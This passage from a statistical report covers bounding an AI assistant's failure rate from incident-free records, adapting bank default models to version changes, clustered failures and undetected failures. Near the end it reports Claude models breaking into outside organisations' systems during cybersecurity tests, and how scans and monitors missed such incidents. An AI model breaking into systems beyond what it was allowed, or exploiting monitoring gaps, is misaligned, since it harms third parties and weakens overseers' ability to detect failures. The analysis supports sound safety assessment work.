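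A model's name is therefore an unreliable label. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with tests that another project had run in August under the same API name. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o gave similar results in both months, so differences in test procedure probably don't explain the reversal. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that one model's listed entry alternated between two versions within minutes, though the study did not test whether the answers changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one Claude model's code passed all its tests one day, but its code failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but a single case could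 also be random variation.

An AI system's environment can change while the model stays the same. For example, attackers who automate their work might target an AI agent more often without using new methods. Each attack would be as likely to succeed as before, but a larger share of sessions would be attacks.

If only the mix of sessions has changed, the assessor can adjust the bound by multiplying it by the largest ratio of any class's future share to its share of the record. Suppose the record has 10,000 sessions without a failure, of which 100 were attacks, and attacks then rise from 1% to 10% of sessions. Ignoring the change gives a 95% bound of 0.03%. In the worst case consistent with the record, however, ordinary sessions never fail and 3% of attacks succeed, so the new overall failure rate would be 0.3%, ten times the unadjusted bound. No multiplier is large enough if users adopt a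 tool that is absent from the record, because its earlier share was zero. If attackers also become more skilled, more than 3% of attacks could succeed, and the adjusted bound may not hold.

Sometimes one part of a system stays the same while the rest changes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses driverless cars that receive software updates during testing. A constant failure rate might still be a reasonable first approximation if simple, unchanging safety systems prevent most accidents. The same argument could apply to an assistant that can pay only the accounts on an unchanged approved list. But a new model may make different mistakes, including some that the safety system was not designed to catch.

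They also fit trends to the number of times human drivers had to take over from Waymo's cars, and check each forecast against later data. This works because takeovers are common enough to show a trend, whereas a record with no incidents has no trend to fit. A fall in takeovers also would not prove that accidents had become rarer.

### Counting only the current version

The simplest remedy is to restart the count after every significant change, which requires a reliable version log and enough traffic. If the system changes every 12 days, a service with 100,000 sessions a day collects 1.2 million sessions between changes, enough for a bound of 2.5 failures per million. A deployment with 400 sessions in the same period would never get a bound below 0.75%.

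Restarting the count with each new version can also erase failures from the record. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 sessions, and after each failure the developer releases a fix that doesn't change the rate, so the current version's record is always clean. If the assessor calculates the bound on a date set in advance, the bound will be too low at most 5% of the time, as intended. But a developer who can choose when to calculate it has about an 80% chance of finding a clean run of 3,000 sessions somewhere in 30,000, and can then publish a bound just below the true rate. The assessor should therefore set the date in advance and publish the earlier versions' failures beside the new bound.

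The Basel Committee, by contrast, requires banks to base PD estimates on at least five years of data from at least one source, and on a longer period if they have relevant older data. A bank that counted only the good years since the last recession would set its PDs too low. A five-year minimum would make little sense for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old and its models have changed many times. But an AI system's record should also include difficult conditions, such as a month with many attacks, and an assessor who restarts the count after each update may lose the only such month.

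### Giving old records less weight

Instead of discarding old sessions, the assessor can count each as a fraction w of a new one. The 95% bound becomes:

3 / (n_new + w × n_old)

In the Bayesian version, the old sessions add w × n_old to the prior's parameter b. The assessor can justify a particular weight by limiting how much worse the new version could be. If its failure rate is at most 1/w times the old one, the chance of the whole clean record is at most e^(−p(n_new + w × n_old)), where p is the new rate. That chance is below 5% whenever p is above the weighted bound. For 400 new and 600 old sessions:

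| Weight w | Effective number of sessions | 95% bound | What the assessor must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% | Nothing about the old version |
| 1/3 | 600 | 0.50% | The new rate is at most three times the old |
| 1/2 | 700 | 0.43% | The new rate is at most twice the old |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | The new rate is no higher than the old |

A weight of one half is a definite claim about the new version, and a clean record provides no evidence for it. A wrong weight matters most when the old record is long. Suppose the old version ran 100,000 sessions with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and the new one has run 400 with a rate of 1 in 1,000. There is a 61% chance that all of these sessions were clean. With a weight of one half, the bound would then be 0.006%, about 17 times lower than the new version's true rate. The assessor can limit the error by capping the total weight of the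 old sessions at the number of new ones, so that the old sessions can at most halve the bound.

Weights can also shrink with age. If a system has 1,000 clean sessions every month and each session's weight halves every month, the effective number of sessions approaches 2,000 and the bound never falls below 0.15%. This suits a system that changes gradually, but after a sudden change even last month's sessions may be irrelevant. In a passage Tasche quotes, the Basel rules similarly require a larger margin of conservatism where the data are less satisfactory.

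### Arguing that the new version is no worse

A weight of 1 requires certainty that the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what an assessor can claim with less than certainty. Some regulators already accept informal versions of the argument. In the US, a new medical device can qualify for simplified approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. Littlewood and colleagues express the belief as a probability c:

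P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

They then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The table compares the worst-case average failure rate with the posterior mean from a uniform prior, which ignores the old version:

| Clean sessions with the new version | Worst case with the no-worse argument | Uniform prior, new sessions only |
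|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Before any sessions, the worst case is 11% because the two doubts, of 1% and 10%, allow for a new version that always fails. A few clean sessions make that very unlikely, so the argument helps most just after an update. The advantage is gone by 1,000 sessions. The worst case never falls below 0.1%, however long the clean record, because the assessor's statements allow both versions to have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%.

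To get below this floor, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old version's failure rate was well below 0.1%. If the assessor gives that rate a complete beta prior with a mean of about 0.1%, the floor falls to about 0.01% when c is 90% and 0.001% when c is 99%.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one example, the old version's failure rate has a beta distribution with a = 0.9 and b = 900. After 100,000 clean sessions with the new version, copying that distribution gives a posterior mean of 9 failures per million sessions, while the worst case is 26. Under the copied prior, a new version that improves on the old one could have a very low failure rate, and the clean record shifts most of the probability to such rates. In the worst case, a new version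 that replaces a bad old one improves only enough to get through the sessions without a failure.

The assessor also needs to justify the value of c. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% is cautious, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system could justify a higher figure, although the check might interact badly with the rest of the system. Retraining a language model changes its behaviour much more widely than a bug fix does. An assessor who believes the new version is no worse overall shouldn't assume the same for payments alone, because an update can break particular tasks, as Sheng and Lu found with coding problems. Their finding doesn't prove that an update raises the overall failure rate.

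The same mathematics applies when the environment changes but the system does not, with c as the probability that the new environment is no harsher. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit that had worked on Ariane 4. Its engineers believed the new rocket would be no more demanding for the unit, but they were wrong, and the first flight failed in 1996.

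## Allowing for failures that come in clusters

Even if the assessor pools the record correctly, the bound can be too low when failures tend to cluster. From 1992 to 1997, no borrower with an investment-grade rating from Moody's defaulted. Tasche reproduces the figures, which cover 11,876 borrower-years and give a 95% bound of 0.025% a year. In 2002, 14 of 3,128 such borrowers defaulted, a rate of 0.45%, or 18 times the bound. The average for 1990 to 2010 was 0.10%, four times the bound. Two years without defaults, 2006 and 2007, later gave a bound of 0.05%, but in 2008 the rate was again 0.45%.

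The formula failed because it assumes that defaults are independent. If they were, and the rate stayed at 0.10%, the chance of six such years would have been about 1 in 160,000. The actual defaults were clustered, with 39 of the 54 in three of the 21 years (2002, 2008 and 2009) and none in eleven others. The bound may well have been right for conditions in the mid-1990s, but a bank also has to withstand defaults in later years.

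### The one-factor model

To allow for good and bad years, Pluto and Tasche use the model behind the Basel capital rules. Borrower i defaults if the value of its assets changes over the year by less than a threshold:

√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

S is the shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and is called the systemic factor in credit models. ξᵢ (xi) is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ is that distribution's cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the threshold that gives each borrower a long-run PD of p. The *asset correlation* ρ (rho) sets how much a borrower's outcome depends on the shared factor rather than on the borrower's own luck.

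Once S has taken a value s, defaults are independent again, but at a PD that belongs to that year:

G(s) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × s) / √(1 − ρ))

With a long-run PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 12%, three kinds of year look like this:

| Year | S | PD in that year | Chance that none of 300 borrowers defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −2 | 4.1% | less than 0.001% |
| Middling | 0 | 0.66% | 14% |
| Good | +2 | 0.06% | 82% |

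The PD is below its long-run average in about two years out of three, so, as Dwyer notes, even a correct model predicts too many defaults in most years.

To get the overall chance of a clean year, the assessor averages over all values of S, with φ as the density of the normal distribution:

Chance of no defaults = ∫ φ(s) × (1 − G(s))ⁿ ds

For 300 borrowers with a PD of 1%, this comes to 23%, compared with 4.9% under independence. A clean year therefore no longer rules out a PD of 1%. The upper bound is the PD at which the integral equals 5%. Pluto and Tasche solve for it numerically:

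| Confidence level | Bound for 300 borrowers, independent | Bound at 12% asset correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| 75% | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 1.89% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 99% | 1.52% | 5.30% |

Correlation raises the bound by about 60% at the 50% confidence level and nearly triples it at the 95% level. The effect is larger at 95% because high confidence levels depend on rare events, and a lucky year for the whole economy is much more likely than 300 borrowers each avoiding default by separate luck.

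In their earlier version, Pluto and Tasche prove that correlation can never lower the bound for a clean record. The chance of a clean record at a given PD z is (1 − z)ⁿ, which is convex, so its average over good and bad years is at least as large as its value at the average PD. The earlier finding that differences between an assistant's uses only make the bound more conservative is consistent with this, because it applies when the record contains the whole mix. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.3% and the assistant runs 1,000 sessions in a month. If half the sessions never fail and half fail at 0.6%, the chance of a clean record is 4.9%, slightly less than with equal rates. If a coin toss instead decides whether all the month's sessions fail at 0% or at 0.6%, the chance is 50%.

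Pluto and Tasche initially suggested that a bank could avoid the integral by using the simple formula with a higher confidence level. In the 2005 version they added that nobody knew how to choose that level. To match the correlated bound of 2.78% with 300 borrowers, the simple formula needs a level of 99.98%. With 800 borrowers, the correlated bound is 1.31% and the level needed is 99.997%. An assessor would have to solve the correlated model first to find the right confidence level.

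Tasche's later figures are for one default among 1,000 borrowers, at two asset correlations that the Basel rules suggest for companies:

| Estimate of the PD | Independent | Asset correlation 18% | Asset correlation 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% upper bound | 0.17% | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| 75% upper bound | 0.27% | 0.94% | 1.34% |
| 90% upper bound | 0.39% | 1.94% | 2.91% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.20% | 1.70% | 2.72% |

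The posterior mean rises the most, almost 14-fold at the higher correlation, because even a quite high PD can now produce only one default in a good year. Capping the prior at 10% made no difference to the mean for 250 independent borrowers, but at a correlation of 24% it lowers the mean from 5.1% to 3.5%, so the assessor has to justify the cap as well.

Extra borrowers also lower the bound less when defaults are correlated. Going from 125 borrowers to 2,000, still with one default, divides the 90% bound by 16 under independence but by less than six at a correlation of 24%. Extra years help more. For 300 borrowers with no defaults in five years, Pluto and Tasche get a 95% bound of 0.37%, using a model in which the state of the economy partly carries over from one year to the next. For 1,500 borrowers with no defaults in a single year, the same model would give about 0.8%, because the same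 number of borrower-years would all depend on one year's economy.

### Two meanings of "beta-binomial"

The same question arises for an AI system, where the beta-binomial distribution is easier to use than the one-factor model. But statisticians use the beta-binomial for two different situations, and confusing them can make a record with no incidents look like far stronger evidence than it is.

The earlier forecasts assumed that the system had one fixed failure rate, and the beta distribution described the assessor's uncertainty about it. Each clean session therefore made low rates more credible for next month as well as this one. In its second use, the beta distribution describes real variation in the rate, and each month or customer gets a new rate drawn from it. De Finetti's theorem allows the assessor to treat exchangeable sessions as if they shared one rate, but sessions from a single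 month cannot show whether next month's rate will be the same.

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions a month, and the beta distribution has a = 1 and b = 999, so its mean is 0.1%:

| | One fixed, unknown rate | A new rate every month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first month is clean | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Expected failure rate in the second month, if the first was clean | 0.009% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the second month is clean, if the first was | 52% | 9.1% |

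The first row is the same for both models because they use the same formula for a single month. A clean first month therefore doesn't change the odds between them, although their predictions for what comes next differ by a factor of eleven. A clean second month would favour the fixed rate by almost six to one, but only over a varying rate with a mean of 0.1%. A rate that varies around a much lower mean predicts two clean months as well as a fixed one does, so even a long series of clean months can't show that the rate is steady.

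### How far correlation raises the bound

In the varying-rate model, two sessions from the same month have a within-group correlation of r = 1/(a + b + 1). When failures are rare and one session in a month is known to have failed, the probability that any other given session in that month fails is about p + r. At r = 0.001, a known failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of each other session that month.

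The chance that a month with n sessions is clean is B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), with B as the beta function. The assessor fixes r, sets this chance to 5% and solves for the mean rate a/(a + b):

| Clean sessions, all in one month | Independent | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.43% | 1.25% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.065% | 0.44% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.033% | 0.26% |

For 100,000 sessions, a correlation of 0.001 multiplies the bound by 22, and a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by 146. Correlations this small are easy to miss in a chart, but they matter because they apply to every pair of sessions, and 100,000 sessions form about five billion pairs. With such correlations, a further hundredfold increase in traffic only about halves the bound. At a correlation of 0.01, ten million clean sessions in one month support about the same bound as 1,140 independent ones.

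Longer observation lowers the bound more than extra traffic does, as it did for the banks. At r = 0.001, 1.2 million incident-free sessions in one month give a bound of 0.042%. The same number spread over twelve months gives 0.005%, provided that each month's failure rate is independent of the others.

Kaur describes a quicker correction, the *design effect*, for safety tests whose prompts come from a limited number of templates. For groups of m prompts, the assessor divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation within a group. Groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. If the 520 prompts in the AdvBench test set were grouped this way, they would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the bound after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model and calls the design effect a first-order heuristic because it comes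 from a formula for variance.

The two methods can give very different bounds. For 100,000 sessions in one month at r = 0.001, the design effect leaves 990 effective sessions and a bound of 0.30%, almost five times the beta-binomial figure. Even the higher bound is not a safe maximum. Suppose the assistant has no failures in one month out of 20 and a failure rate of 2% in the other 19. The within-group correlation is still only about 0.001, and there is still a 5% chance of observing a month without failures, but the average failure rate is 1.9%. An assessor who knows only the correlation, and not how monthly failure rates are distributed, can't claim a bound below 1.9%.

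### What AI failures have in common

The credit model assumes that one normally distributed factor, the state of the economy, affects every borrower. AI systems have several shared factors, and some of them don't behave like an economy.

The most obvious common factor is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since every user is served by the same set. Two companies can run their businesses differently, but a request that makes the assistant fail for one customer will probably make it fail for any other customer who sends something similar. Shared weights alone do not make failures cluster in time. If such requests arrive at random, the failure rate is fixed but unknown, and the ordinary bound applies. Failures cluster when many people send similar requests at once, for instance when a tax form changes and many people ask about it in the same week.

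A faulty update is closer to a recession. It raises the failure rate of every session from its release until the developer withdraws it, and the months before the release contain no sign of it. Counting only the current version, as the previous section considered, deals with past updates, but a bound for next year also has to allow for future ones.

A circulating exploit, a way past the safeguards that attackers share, is the worst fit for a bell curve. The failure rate may be close to zero before anyone publishes the exploit and can jump within hours afterwards. Suppose this happens in one month out of 20 and that 2% of sessions fail in such a month, so the long-run failure rate is 0.1%. At 100,000 sessions a month, the assistant has a 54% chance of a year without failures. After such a year, the usual formula would give a bound of 0.00025%, which is 400 times lower than the long-run rate.

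Smaller clusters form within a single customer or task. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects reasons why failures cluster from earlier research on conventional software. A failure can corrupt a program's internal state, so that the next run fails too, or a series of similar inputs can keep the program in a region where it always fails. An AI agent has the first problem when it writes a false note into its own memory and later relies on it.

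### Which correlation an assessor could defend

A clean record can't show how strong the correlation is. Tasche estimates it from default histories by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the record most probable, and notes that without any defaults every estimate is zero. One default may not be enough. In an invented history of 1,000 borrower-years with one default, the estimated asset correlation was still zero, and the 95% upper bound on the default rate was 0.47%. When Tasche assumed a correlation of 18% and let conditions persist between years, the bound for the same record was 1.19%.

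The 21 years of Moody's data did contain enough defaults to estimate the asset correlation, which came out at 24%. With that estimate, the 95% bound on the long-run PD is 0.45%, compared with 0.13% if the defaults had been independent. A bank in 1997, looking back on its six years without defaults, would have estimated a correlation of zero and seen no need for a correction.

Banks can use the values in the Basel rules, although Tasche sees "no convincing rationale" for preferring those in the table above, and Pluto and Tasche admit that the choice is partly "a matter of taste". AI assessors have no official values. They also can't copy the 12%, because it is the correlation between asset values, and the correlation between defaults is far smaller. At an asset correlation of 12%, the default correlation is about 0.012 for borrowers with a PD of 1% and 0.0024 for those with a PD of 0.1%. So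 the values of 0.001 and 0.01 in the table for AI sessions are roughly the default correlations that bank regulators have long assumed for companies.

Correlations measured on AI systems are mostly higher, but they concern smaller groups and more common events. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the correlation between different attempts at the same task ranges from 0.25 to 0.81, which is unsurprising because some tasks are hard. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) finds correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between coding agents' sessions in the same code repository, on measures such as how far an agent departed from its plan. Kaur cites a developer's disclosure that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. A bound for a whole deployment requires the correlation between serious failures in the same month, and none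 of these figures provides it.

They are more useful for clusters within customers. The assistant's 1,000 clean sessions came from 20 customers with 50 sessions each. If the customers are independent of one another, the beta-binomial model gives:

| Correlation within a customer | 95% bound on the failure rate per session |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% |
| 0.155 (the highest repository figure) | 1.1% |
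| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 14% |

The last row equals the bound per customer-month from the section on exposure units. If all of a customer's sessions succeed or fail together, the record contains only 20 independent observations. For this assistant, 0.30% is hard to defend, and a bound near 1% is more reasonable. Even the higher bound doesn't account for anything that could affect all 20 customers at once.

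For such deployment-wide factors, an assessor who can't justify any particular correlation can count months instead of sessions. After twelve clean months, the 95% bound on the share of months with any failure is 22%. This assumes that the months are independent, but it needs no assumption about how failures are correlated within a month. To turn the bound into a failure rate, the assessor has to limit the share of a month's sessions that could fail. If the developer can show that it would notice a faulty update or exploit and stop it within a day, at most one-thirtieth of a month's sessions would be affected, and the long-run rate would be at most 22% × 1/30, or about 0.7%. That is nearly 3,000 times the figure from the simple formula for 1.2 million sessions, but the developer can test the one-day assumption with a drill, which is not possible for a correlation assumed from a record without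 failures.

### When more clean sessions lower confidence

An assessor may think that failures are probably independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao work out what that doubt costs. Their model has two unknowns: the failure rate p, and λ (lambda), the probability that the session after a failure also fails. If λ equals p, the sessions are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in runs and so do successes. The chance of n clean sessions is:

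(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals p, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is 1, it is 1 − p for any n, because every later session has the same outcome as the first.

Two of the three assessors in the section on priors now want to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. One has a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 10,000, and the other has a = 0.1 and b = 1,000. Each has a 5% doubt that failures are positively correlated. (Salako and Zhao add a 5% doubt about negative correlation, which makes almost no difference.) Conservative Bayesian inference assigns the doubt in the most damaging way the assessor's beliefs allow, to systems that break the claim and have a λ of 1. The worst-case confidence in the claim is then approximately:

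| Clean sessions | a = 1, independence certain | a = 1, 5% doubt | a = 0.1, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 93% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 17% | 91% |

The first assessor's confidence rises, peaks at about 83%, and then falls. A million clean sessions are likely only if the failure rate is around one in a million or lower, or if the sessions are so strongly correlated that one success guarantees the rest. This assessor gave the first explanation a probability of about 1% in advance and the second 5%, so the second becomes the more likely explanation. The other assessor had already put 53% on rates below one in a million. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually tends to zero with any continuous prior and any nonzero probability that sessions are positively correlated. But the other assessor's confidence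 would fall to one half only after about 10¹⁶ clean sessions.

It seems absurd for good results to count against a system, and the worst case is odd if taken literally. If λ is exactly 1, a system that gets through its first session without failing will never fail. The assessor then loses confidence because the system might be one that will never fail, but whose failure rate is above 1 in 10,000 only because its first session could have failed. A forecast of the next few sessions would not collapse in the same way. Salako and Zhao suggest investigating whether other measures, such as the chance of future operation without failures, are less sensitive to doubts about independence.

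The same problem arises with a slightly less extreme system, one that typically runs for ten million sessions without a failure and then fails 1,000 times in a row. Its long-run failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but if it is working now, it has a 90% chance of completing its next million sessions without a failure. If it does, those sessions would not distinguish it from a system that fails once in ten million. The Moody's borrowers behaved rather like this, as would an assistant that works well until someone publishes an exploit.

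The result doesn't depend on this model either. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in a newer model of driverless-car software that distinguishes false alarms from missed hazards. They note that driving data can cluster by route and weather, so a fleet can have a long benign stretch without being safe.

So the final descent to zero reflects worst-case priors more than any real system, but the peak is a useful warning that, past that point, more sessions of the same kind mostly support the pessimistic explanations for a clean record along with the optimistic one. Salako and Zhao list several pessimistic explanations: the inputs may have been unusually easy, the procedure that generates test cases may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the check that should detect failures may be broken.

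Their companion paper describes two ways to avoid the decline. The first is a justified belief that the system may have no faults. Salako and Zhao use the example of a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor considers 70% likely to be fault-free. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, worst-case confidence in the claim then rises towards 93% and stays there. An assessor might be able to justify such a belief about the assistant's payment-blocking code, but hardly about its language model.

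The second way out is to see a few failures. If a system fails once and then recovers, λ can't be 1, because a perfectly correlated system would have kept failing. Further clean sessions can then raise confidence towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases how many are needed. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation was at least as strong as the belief that the system met its design target, worst-case confidence is zero however many clean sessions follow.

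An assessor can test the pessimistic explanations directly, without causing a serious failure. Feeding known failures to the detector shows whether it works, and deliberately running the system under different conditions shows whether the earlier ones were too easy. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would reach the first assessor's peak in about five hours, so for a busy AI system, within the first day these checks become more valuable than extra traffic.

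## Allowing for failures that nobody detected or reported

Lenders rarely miss a default, so Pluto and Tasche's formulas have no term for undetected defaults. A bound on an AI assistant's failure rate needs one, because a failed session is recorded as clean unless someone notices and reports the failure.

### Correcting the bound

The *detection probability*, d, is the probability that a failure becomes an incident in the record that the assessor is using. A session adds an incident to the record only if the assistant fails and somebody detects and records the failure, which has probability p × d. If failures escape detection independently of one another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − pd)ⁿ. By the rule of three, the 95% bound on p × d is about 3/n, and dividing by d gives the bound on the failure rate itself:

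p ≤ 3/(n × d)

If one failure in five is recorded, d is 0.2 and the bound is 15/n. For the assistant with 1,000 clean sessions, the bound rises from 0.30% to 1.5%, the same as for 200 clean sessions if every failure were recorded.

An assessor who knows nothing about d might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of a clean record is then an average over those values. Writing x for a possible detection probability, and using e^(−npx) as a close approximation to (1 − px)ⁿ:

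Chance of a clean record = ∫ e^(−npx) dx = (1 − e^(−np))/(np)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This falls to 5% when np is 20, so the bound is about 20/n. The average value of d is one half, but putting one half into the simple formula would give only 6/n. The low values of d make the difference, as the table shows:

| What the assessor assumes about d | 95% bound | Bound after 1,000 clean sessions |
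|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 3/n | 0.30% |
| d = 0.5 | 6/n | 0.60% |
| Anywhere from 0.2 to 1, all equally likely | 6.6/n | 0.66% |
| d = 0.2 | 15/n | 1.5% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 20/n | 2.0% |
| d = 0.01 | 300/n | 30% |

Ruling out detection probabilities below 0.2 cuts the upper bound on the failure rate from 20/n to 6.6/n, so an assessor benefits most from evidence that detection is not very poor.

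If d, the probability that a failure is recorded, can be arbitrarily small, a clean record can't bound the failure rate below 100%. Suppose the assistant fails in every session but only one failure in 20,000 is recorded. A run of 1,000 sessions then has a 95% chance of producing no recorded failures. Collecting more sessions doesn't help, because a smaller d would make the longer clean record just as likely.

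The simple formula also assumes that each failure is missed independently of the others. If a monitor catches each failure with probability one half, the bound is 6/n. But if there is a 50% chance that the monitor was off for the whole period, the chance of recording no failures is at least 50% whatever the failure rate, so no 95% bound exists. The same is true whenever the chance that the monitor was off throughout exceeds 5%.

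With perfect detection, a uniform prior on the failure rate p gave almost the same bound as the confidence method. With uniform priors on both p and the detection probability d, the Bayesian calculation gives an even weaker bound, with a 95% credible bound of 69% after 1,000 clean sessions and still 49% after a million. These bounds are so high because a high failure rate with a very small d is consistent with a clean record, and the uniform prior puts most of its weight on high failure rates. The prior taken earlier from a developer's previous assistants (a = 1, b = 1,999) gives a more sensible result, but the 1,000 sessions lower its bound only from 0.15% to 0.12%, compared with 0.10% under perfect detection.

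Some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others. Suppose customers always notice a payment to the wrong account but notice a misquoted contract term only one time in ten. If the two kinds are equally common, d averages 0.55 and the bound is 0.54%. But a clean record can't show that they are equally common, and if every failure were a misquoted term, the bound would be 3%. It is therefore safest to use the lowest d among the kinds of failure the definition covers.

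### Planting known failures

The most direct way to measure d is to plant failures and see how many the monitors and reviewers catch. Suppose the assessor adds 100 fabricated sessions to the stream, each containing a failure, and they catch 80. The estimate of d is 0.8, with a 97.5% lower confidence bound of 0.71. The assessor can combine this with a 97.5% upper bound on p × d, which is 3.7/n, and the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%. For 1,000 sessions with no detected failures, dividing the upper bound by the lower one gives a bound on p of 0.52%. Dividing the 95% bound on p × d, 0.30%, by 0.8 would give only 0.37%, because it ignores the uncertainty in d.

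Using planted failures to measure detection assumes that they are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers can't tell they are planted. The first assumption is the weaker one, because assessors can plant only failures they have thought of, and they have probably told the monitor's designers to look for the same ones. The method also tests only monitors and reviewers, because measuring how often customers complain would require giving real customers wrong answers.

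### Comparing two detection channels

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works for failures if two channels look for them independently. Suppose that over one month users complain about 30 failures and an automatic monitor flags 40, with 12 failures on both lists:

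- Users found 12 of the monitor's 40, so their detection probability is about 30%.
- The monitor found 12 of the users' 30, so its detection probability is about 40%.
- The estimated total is 30 × 40/12 = 100 failures.
- The two lists contain 58 different failures, so d for the combined record is about 58%.

With only 12 failures in common, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130, which puts d between 45% and 90%.

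When no incidents have been recorded, both lists are empty and there is nothing to compare. The assessor has to estimate d from milder, more common events, such as wrong answers that did no harm, and assume the same d applies to serious failures. People may notice serious failures more readily, but anyone who might be blamed has more reason not to report them.

Capture-recapture also assumes that both channels cover the same period and use the same definition of failure, that the assessor can tell when two reports describe the same failure, and that failures that are easy for one channel to catch are not also easier for the other. The last assumption usually fails in a way that overstates d, which makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose that 50 of 100 failures are obvious, with each channel independently catching 80% of them, and that neither channel can detect the other 50. Each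 channel finds 40 failures and they share 32, so the formula estimates a total of 50. Together the channels have found 48 failures, so the assessor would put d at 96% when it is really 48%.

Two searches by the AI company Anthropic show how failures can go undetected. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while preparing material for the independent evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

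The two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so a capture-recapture estimate gives a total of four, with none missed. That estimate deserves little weight, because Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the wider search, and both searches depended on recognising that a model had internet access. The comparison is more useful for bounding the July scan's detection rate, since the scan caught at most three-quarters of the incidents.

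*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services that implies a similar ceiling. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in that study. The monitors therefore caught at most 62%, and less if some incidents went undetected. At d = 0.62, the bound for 1,000 clean sessions would be 0.48%, and an assessor who relied only on such monitors could not justify a lower one.

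Detection can be much better in other industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bound based on those reports would need to rise by only about a tenth to allow for the unreported collisions. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic employees supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7% filed by others. An AI developer could likewise collect reports from customers, staff and outside researchers, although wrong answers are much harder to recognise than damage to an aircraft.

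### Auditing random sessions

Instead of estimating d for the whole record, the assessor can pick sessions at random and have experts examine each one thoroughly. If the experts would catch any failure, 200 audited sessions without one support the same 1.5% bound as 1,000 sessions at d = 0.2. The assessor can also combine the two kinds of evidence, with r audited sessions counting in full and the rest at a discount:

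p ≤ 3/(r + d × (n − r))

With 200 of the 1,000 sessions audited, this gives 3/360, or 0.83%.

An audit can also estimate d, but only if it finds some failures. Suppose auditors find ten minor failures, two of which the ordinary channels had recorded. The estimate of d is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%. Using the low end of that interval would raise the bound for 1,000 clean sessions to about 15%.

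The sample must be random, which rules out sessions chosen because a monitor flagged them. In Anthropic's wider search, an initial scan passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, leaving about 98% without a closer look. A random audit of the unflagged transcripts would test that scan, but not very strictly. If auditors read 3,000 and found nothing, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain an incident. Audits can show that a monitor isn't missing common failures, but they are poor at ruling out rare ones.

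Auditors also need enough information to recognise a failure. A transcript may show that the assistant recommended a supplier but not that the supplier went bankrupt while holding the customer's deposit. Auditors have to contact the customer to find harms that appear only later and outside the transcript.

### Checking against a mandatory register

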